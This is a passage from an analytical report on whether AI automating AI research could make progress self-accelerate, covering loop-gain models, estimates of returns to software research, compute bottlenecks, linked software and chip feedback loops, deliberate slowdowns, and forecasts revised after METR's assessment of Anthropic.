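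Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate narrow capability, which helps to improve algorithms, from broad capability, which affects the economy. Only narrow capability appears in their condition for self-sustaining acceleration in algorithmic efficiency. For broad capability to accelerate too, better algorithms must keep improving it at a sufficient rate. Suppose the first doubling of efficiency makes AI 10 per cent more useful to the economy, the second 5 per cent, the third 2.5 per cent, and so on. The total gain in usefulness then never exceeds about 21 per cent, however quickly the doublings arrive.

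Narrow progress alone would limit the effects of an acceleration rather than prevent one, but it can also weaken the feedback. Customers pay mainly for broad usefulness, so a developer whose models improve only at optimisation will have less new revenue to spend on chips. And if the next important algorithm depends on judgement or an original idea, a system that is good only at optimising will stall once it has improved everything else.

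Some evidence suggests a gap between narrow and broad progress. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. Between June and October 2026, the length of the real research tasks that OpenAI's models completed 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's time horizon, and fell well behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid progress. But Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, where the evidence for acceleration is strongest, and progress can fall short of those forecasts and still be fast.

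The gap is larger in the wider economy. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three. Slow adoption explains some of this, so the survey is weak evidence about what the models can do.

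METR gives a reason to doubt that benchmarks always overstate AI's progress. A German translation of its summary, *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* (uncutnews.ch), mentions evidence that Anthropic's capability index has sometimes risen more slowly than AI's real-world effects.

Narrow progress could also lead to broad progress. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a system designed only to raise a benchmark score that discovers an algorithm that learns from very few examples and keeps learning after release. Such a model could learn messy work on the job, without thousands of scored attempts. One discovery of this kind could close much of the gap, so narrowness is a less dependable restraint than a shortage of chips.

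### Slowing down on purpose

In September 2026, during METR's assessment of Anthropic, Amodei called for AI developers to slow down so that safety work could catch up. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Musk's SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Donald Trump disagreed. ETV Bharat reports that Trump's administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves. Neither voluntary restraint nor regulation had visibly slowed Anthropic by October, though Amodei's call had had little time to take effect.

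Even if Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining stopped all work, it would delay later milestones by only six weeks, and growth would then continue at the same rate. The company's 14-day wait before using a new model for research has a more lasting effect, because it would lengthen every three-month cycle by about 15 per cent.

Neither delay lowers the loop gain, which depends on how much improvement eventually returns, not how soon. A loop above the threshold would still accelerate, but later. To bring it below the threshold, a developer would have to use less AI in its research or give that research fewer chips. Kirgis and colleagues report that Anthropic deliberately limited Claude Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research. This may weaken the loop at other companies that use the model, but Anthropic still has its unreleased models.

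Local opposition to data centres can reduce the supply of chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite figures from *The Economist* that it led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and of $85 billion worth over three years. If AI capital spending is now close to $1 trillion a year, $85 billion is about a month's spending. Some developers will also have built elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues also note that the Trump administration reacted to Mythos despite its earlier hands-off approach, so policy could tighten quickly after a frightening model or a serious accident.

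### Lasting limits and temporary delays

METR tentatively found no major bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, experimental compute or data within 12 months. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding, so outsiders cannot judge how thorough the search for bottlenecks was.

The finding is still notable because METR had reasons to expect the opposite. According to the summary on uncutnews.ch, a marked acceleration would be surprising because diminishing returns and the dependence on compute would probably require a remarkable increase in other inputs. METR now sees a substantial risk that further progress will bring even faster acceleration, though it may have overlooked important bottlenecks.

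However, a restraint can keep growth from running away without stopping progress. With a loop gain of 0.47, Anthropic could continue at 1.9 times its old pace for years, and an observer would find nothing blocking progress. METR's finding makes a sudden halt less likely but does not show that the loop gain is near 1.

Human-only tasks and deliberate pauses are more likely to delay acceleration than to prevent it. Better AI reduces the number of tasks that need people, and pauses end unless companies or governments keep renewing them. A shortage of experimental compute, by contrast, gets worse as AI labour becomes more plentiful. If compute and labour are complements, research effort eventually grows only as fast as the compute for experiments, however good the AI researchers become. If that compute tripled every year and the other inputs grew as before, growth in effective compute would eventually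 return to the rate it would have had without feedback. That growth would be fast and steady, but it would last only as long as developers kept adding chips.

No single restraint has to be that strict, because their effects on the loop gain multiply. If the loop gain would otherwise be 1.3, a shortage of experiments that cut it by 15 per cent would leave it at 1.1, still above the threshold of 1. A further 15 per cent cut because people had to supply the judgement would bring it down to 0.94. This balance is fragile, since removing either restraint would put the gain back above 1.

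## What could push the feedback over the threshold?

Shortages of experiments and good judgement might hold the loop gain at 0.94 this year but not next year. The loop gain rises as AI takes over more of the research, and another loop, such as the one that runs through chips, can strengthen a loop that is too weak alone. Fast, steady growth could then be temporary and lead to even faster growth.

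### When AI's share of the research rises

Suppose that research effort combines AI labour with all other inputs, including human work:

research effort = (AI labour)^s × (other inputs)^(1 − s)

The exponent s is AI's share of the research. If doubling algorithmic efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, 1 per cent more efficiency raises research effort by s per cent. The loop gain is then r × s, where r is the return to research. The table is this report's own example and uses r = 1.2.

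| AI's share of the research | Loop gain | Growth eventually multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 0.24 | 1.3 |
| 40 per cent | 0.48 | 1.9 |
| 60 per cent | 0.72 | 3.6 |
| 80 per cent | 0.96 | 25 |
| 90 per cent | 1.08 | No limit |

The same increase in automation speeds up growth much more when automation is already high. Going from 20 to 40 per cent makes growth about one and a half times as fast, while going from 60 to 80 per cent makes it seven times as fast. No laboratory would see growth 25 times as fast, because a loop so close to the threshold takes years to reach its final pace, and AI's share would have changed again by then. But growth would stay steady only if that share stopped rising.

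At Anthropic it still seems to be rising. According to The Indian Express, METR found that AI's part in the acceleration had grown over time, and saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. (The 26 per cent of research that Claude leads counts work done, so it is not a value for s.)

AI's help may also be growing faster than its capability scores suggest. The calibration by Cunningham and colleagues gave every ECI point the same effect, about 9 per cent more research effort. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, infer from METR's results that recent points must have added more than earlier ones. Linch (2026), in a short primer called *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, reports Cotra's estimate that AI now makes research at Anthropic go about ten times as fast. If that gain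 built up over 20 points, a few more than the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8, each point added about 12 per cent, compared with the 15 per cent at which the loop sustains itself if r is 1.

Linch explains that research ten times as fast only doubled the pace of progress because AI does not supply extra chips and researchers find the easiest ideas first. The primer nevertheless suggests that a twofold speed-up could soon become fourfold and then eightfold. Using the earlier inputs, if training compute stays on its old trend, algorithms must improve about 3.4 times as fast to double the overall pace. If that took ten times the research, doubling the pace again would take at least another fivefold increase in research. Such an increase is possible when AI's share is growing, but it is far from guaranteed.

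AI's share cannot exceed 100 per cent, so in this example the loop gain cannot exceed r. Full automation would still make progress much faster. Chan and colleagues estimate that one developer's chips could then run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands of people such companies employ. Whether progress kept accelerating after that would depend on r.

### Is the return to software research above 1?

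Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, explains the role of r with imaginary AI researchers who write papers. One AI writes a paper a month, and two papers double software efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two AIs need three months to write them. If the one after that takes 18, the four AIs now running need four and a half months, and progress fades.

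Now suppose that each doubling requires only 50 per cent more papers than the last. The second doubling then takes a month and a half, and each later one takes three-quarters as long as the one before, so efficiency becomes infinite after eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but in this one the number of researchers grows faster than the difficulty.

Each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last. The table applies this formula with a first doubling that takes one month. Forethought thinks software efficiency has been doubling about every six months, and roughly guesses that it would double every month or two soon after AI took over all the research.

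| Return to research (r) | Each doubling compared with the last | Result with chips held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.8 times as long | 8-fold after a year |
| 0.7 | 35 per cent longer | 32-fold after ten months |
| 1 | The same | About 4,000-fold after a year |
| 1.2 | 11 per cent shorter | Infinite after nine months |
| 3.6 | 39 per cent shorter | Infinite after two and a half months |

Growth that fades can start very fast. Growth would be steady if r were exactly 1, which is unlikely to happen by chance, but Forethought suggests that people could keep growth close to steady. They might impose restrictions when progress felt too fast and lift them when it felt too slow, much as governments did with lockdowns during the Covid pandemic. Steady growth would then last only as long as people kept adjusting the restrictions.

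Forethought's estimate of r relies most on an Epoch AI study of image recognition, which measured effort by the number of researchers in the field. The study's central estimate was 1.4, with a 90 per cent range of 0.8 to 2.4. The same method gave 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard optimisation problem), 1.6 for how much data reinforcement learning needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles.

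These figures need adjusting before being applied to automated research. The image recognition study measured the computing power needed to train a system, but the size of an AI workforce depends on the computing power needed to run one. The study also left out new capabilities, which Forethought considers more important than efficiency. Including them would raise r. On the other hand, the researchers in the data had more computing power every year, which a software-only loop would not have. Davidson and Houlden use a central value of 1.2 for r, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6 that covers every row of the table.

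Davidson and Houlden's model also includes the initial jump in pace, the effort wasted when many researchers work in parallel, and the distance to the limits of software. They estimate about a 60 per cent chance that an explosion would compress more than three years of progress into less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would compress more than ten. A year of progress here means a year at the recent pace of chips and software combined, although all the progress in the model comes from software. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little faith in the specific numbers.

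More recent estimates are slightly higher. Chan and colleagues cite Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who found central values of r from 1.2 to 1.9 across three areas of AI. If r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else limited progress, its pace would rise tenfold within about a year and a half.

Ho and Whitfill doubt that such estimates can settle the question. They measured research effort by counting published papers, but ideas cross between fields. Language models, for example, use residual connections, a technique that owes much to computer vision. Counting more of this outside research could raise r, because university research has probably grown more slowly than research at the companies.

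Their alternative measure uses OpenAI's growth from 2022 to 2025. Spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year, staff 2.3-fold and algorithmic efficiency threefold. If computing accounts for two-thirds of research effort and staff for one-third, r is just under 1. If the supply of chips is fixed, more AI labour would affect only the staff third, so r would effectively fall to about 0.3. The same adjustment would cut even their highest central value from 1.9 to about 0.6. Whether these estimates point to an explosion therefore depends on the shortage of experimental compute.

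The Jones model may also be wrong at the speeds of an intelligence explosion. Economists built it for economies in which research and productivity grow by a few per cent a year, but an explosion would multiply research inputs by orders of magnitude within a few years. The model doesn't limit how much work can happen in parallel, so it implies that enough researchers could finish any project almost at once. In reality, experiments take time, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* discusses how these limits might cause a delay.

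Most such models also count copies of an AI researcher, but a smarter researcher might be worth many copies or very few. Davidson and Houlden quote a guess by Ryan Greenblatt that a million-fold gain in software might mean a thousand times as many copies, each thinking four times as fast and considerably more capable. Nobody has good data on how much the extra capability would add to research.

Ho and Whitfill therefore want experiments, which could measure how much of software progress comes from better data, compare how much research teams discover when given random computing budgets, and test whether methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones. Outsiders would find the last experiment difficult because it eventually requires a frontier-sized run. Patel and Han's tests, which come close to the first experiment, found that data played a large role. Ho and Whitfill had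 suggested that such a result could make a software explosion less likely.

### Two weak loops can make a strong one

A software feedback loop that would fade on its own can still produce explosive growth if better software improves chips and better chips improve software. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of research sectors in which progress in one makes research in others more productive. Higher output also pays for more research, which creates a second feedback channel. In the model, growth explodes if the two channels together overcome diminishing returns.

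A simplified version has two sectors, software and chip technology. Suppose that a 1 per cent improvement in either leads to a further 0.6 per cent in the same sector and 0.5 per cent in the other. The table shows the effects of a 1 per cent improvement in software over later rounds.

| Round | Software gain if the loops are separate | Software gain if they are linked | Chip gain if they are linked |
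|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 per cent | 1.00 per cent | None |
| 1 | 0.60 per cent | 0.60 per cent | 0.50 per cent |
| 2 | 0.36 per cent | 0.61 per cent | 0.60 per cent |
| 4 | 0.13 per cent | 0.73 per cent | 0.73 per cent |
| 8 | 0.02 per cent | 1.07 per cent | 1.07 per cent |

The linked gains shrink at first but soon grow by 10 per cent a round. Mathematicians would put the four effects in a two-by-two grid, or matrix, and call 1.1 its largest eigenvalue, the factor by which the gains eventually grow in each round. It takes the place of the loop gain when there are several sectors, and the network accelerates by itself if it is above 1. For two sectors that would each fade alone, this happens when:

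(1 − a) × (1 − d) < b × c

Here a and d are the effects of each sector on itself, and b and c are their effects on each other. In the example, 0.4 × 0.4 is 0.16, which is less than 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. Extra research funding can also push the feedback over the threshold. If the effects were 0.5 within a sector and 0.4 between sectors, the eigenvalue would be 0.9, and funding that added 0.05 to each of the four effects would raise it to 1.

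In a simulation that Davidson and colleagues based on trends in AI progress, AI does all the software research but only 5 per cent of the work in other sectors. Growth reaches a singularity (it becomes infinite in finite time) within six years. Even a 5 per cent share matters in chip research, because the return to research there has historically been about 5. At that value, if AI does 5 per cent of chip research, 1 per cent more AI labour eventually improves chips by 0.25 per cent (5 × 0.05). The better chips then run more AI researchers and more experiments.

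The next table gives the return to software research at which the software and chip loops together reach the threshold, once AI does all the human work in software research. This is the report's own check, and it assumes that software and chips are the only sectors and that there is no extra money.

| What software research depends on | No chip research automated | 5 per cent of chip research automated |
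|---|---|---|
| AI labour only | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| One-third AI labour, two-thirds experimental compute | 3.0 | 1.5 |

Chips make the most difference where experiments are scarce, because they relieve the shortage. If the return to chip research is 3, Forethought's adjusted value, the 1.5 in the table becomes about 2. Central estimates of r for software run from 1.2 to 1.9, so the loops could fall on either side of the threshold under the pessimistic assumption that experiments are scarce.

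The result does not always require full automation of software research, which is a demanding assumption. If AI labour alone determined the pace of progress and r were 1.2, AI would have to account for 83 per cent of software research before the software loop could sustain itself. If AI also accounted for 5 per cent of chip research, 63 per cent of software research would be enough.

Predictions of when efficiency would reach infinity are much less reliable than predictions of whether its growth would accelerate. In a single loop with r at 1, a fixed number of people and chips, and efficiency that initially triples each year, it would take 18 years with a loop gain of 1.05, six years with 1.15, and less than two years with 1.5. An error of 0.1 in the loop gain can therefore move the date by more than a decade. This calculation ignores physical limits and the years that new chips take to reach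 data centres.

According to Davidson and colleagues, their result holds despite bottlenecks if AI takes over tasks fast enough. The speed of automation therefore matters as much as the returns to research. The effects of sectors on one another are also poorly known. Cunningham and colleagues list as future work a model with several research sectors and an estimate of the threshold that includes economic feedback.

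### Forecasts before and after METR's report

Forecasters have quickly brought forward their dates for when AI will automate long research projects. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a 2025 pilot study, started from the possibility that AI agents would match human researchers on months-long projects in under a decade. In September 2026, Chan and colleagues cited tentative extrapolations in which AI automates months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. The group includes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark. They think the productivity gains from AI have not yet reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion but are probably approaching it.

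In May, Clark put the chance of an AI system building its successor with no human involvement at about 30 per cent by 2027 and roughly 60 per cent by the end of 2028, according to The Decoder.

METR's November report on Anthropic then surprised even forecasters who expected rapid progress. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI has sped up progress there by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model, Daniel Kokotajlo's, had implied a less than 4 per cent chance of such a large speed-up by November. Kokotajlo had also given even odds that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029, meaning AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

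All of them now expect it in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They also see a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50 per cent. He worries that some people now treat full superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome when it is only a possibility.

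Christiano argued in 2018 that the build-up would be long and visible, but he now predicts very rapid progress very soon, according to the same post. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes him warning of a "reasonable chance" that, within six months, a disaster will kill very many people or the government will be overthrown. Most people in the small AI safety community still think such extreme risks are a few years away, according to the magazine.

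Most of these forecasts are about when AI will be able to do the research, not whether progress will then accelerate. A superhuman AI researcher would bring AI's share of the human work close to 100 per cent, but if r were 0.7, or if experiments were scarce enough, the pace would jump and then fade. Lifland and colleagues could therefore be right about 2027 even if no runaway followed. Of the probabilities given here, only Davidson and Houlden's 60 and 20 per cent are about how much progress would speed up, and they assume that AI has already taken over the research.

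Lifland and colleagues estimated in several ways when the superhuman researcher will arrive. If the recent pace continues without further acceleration, the date is July or September 2027. Anthropic's figures for automated work give late 2027, and its employees' reports of their own productivity give mid-2028. These methods agree fairly well, but they all depend on recent trends, mostly at one company, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. A sceptic quoted in Mother Jones thinks METR's redacted report "is missing too much".

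Lifland and colleagues got their earliest date, a median of February 2027, by running their old model and keeping only the runs that match METR's speed-up. Such a speed-up was very unlikely under the model, so the runs they kept are its most extreme. If the model was wrong about how AI research works, those runs are a poor guide to what happens next. The researchers looked for the error but reached no firm conclusion. The dates moved later when they also required the speed-up to have been only 1.2-fold in May.

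Naam found that real work at OpenAI and Google lags behind such forecasts, but AI was still assisting people in the period the finding covers. The finding is therefore stronger evidence against the early dates than against an eventual acceleration. The February 2027 date can be tested soon.
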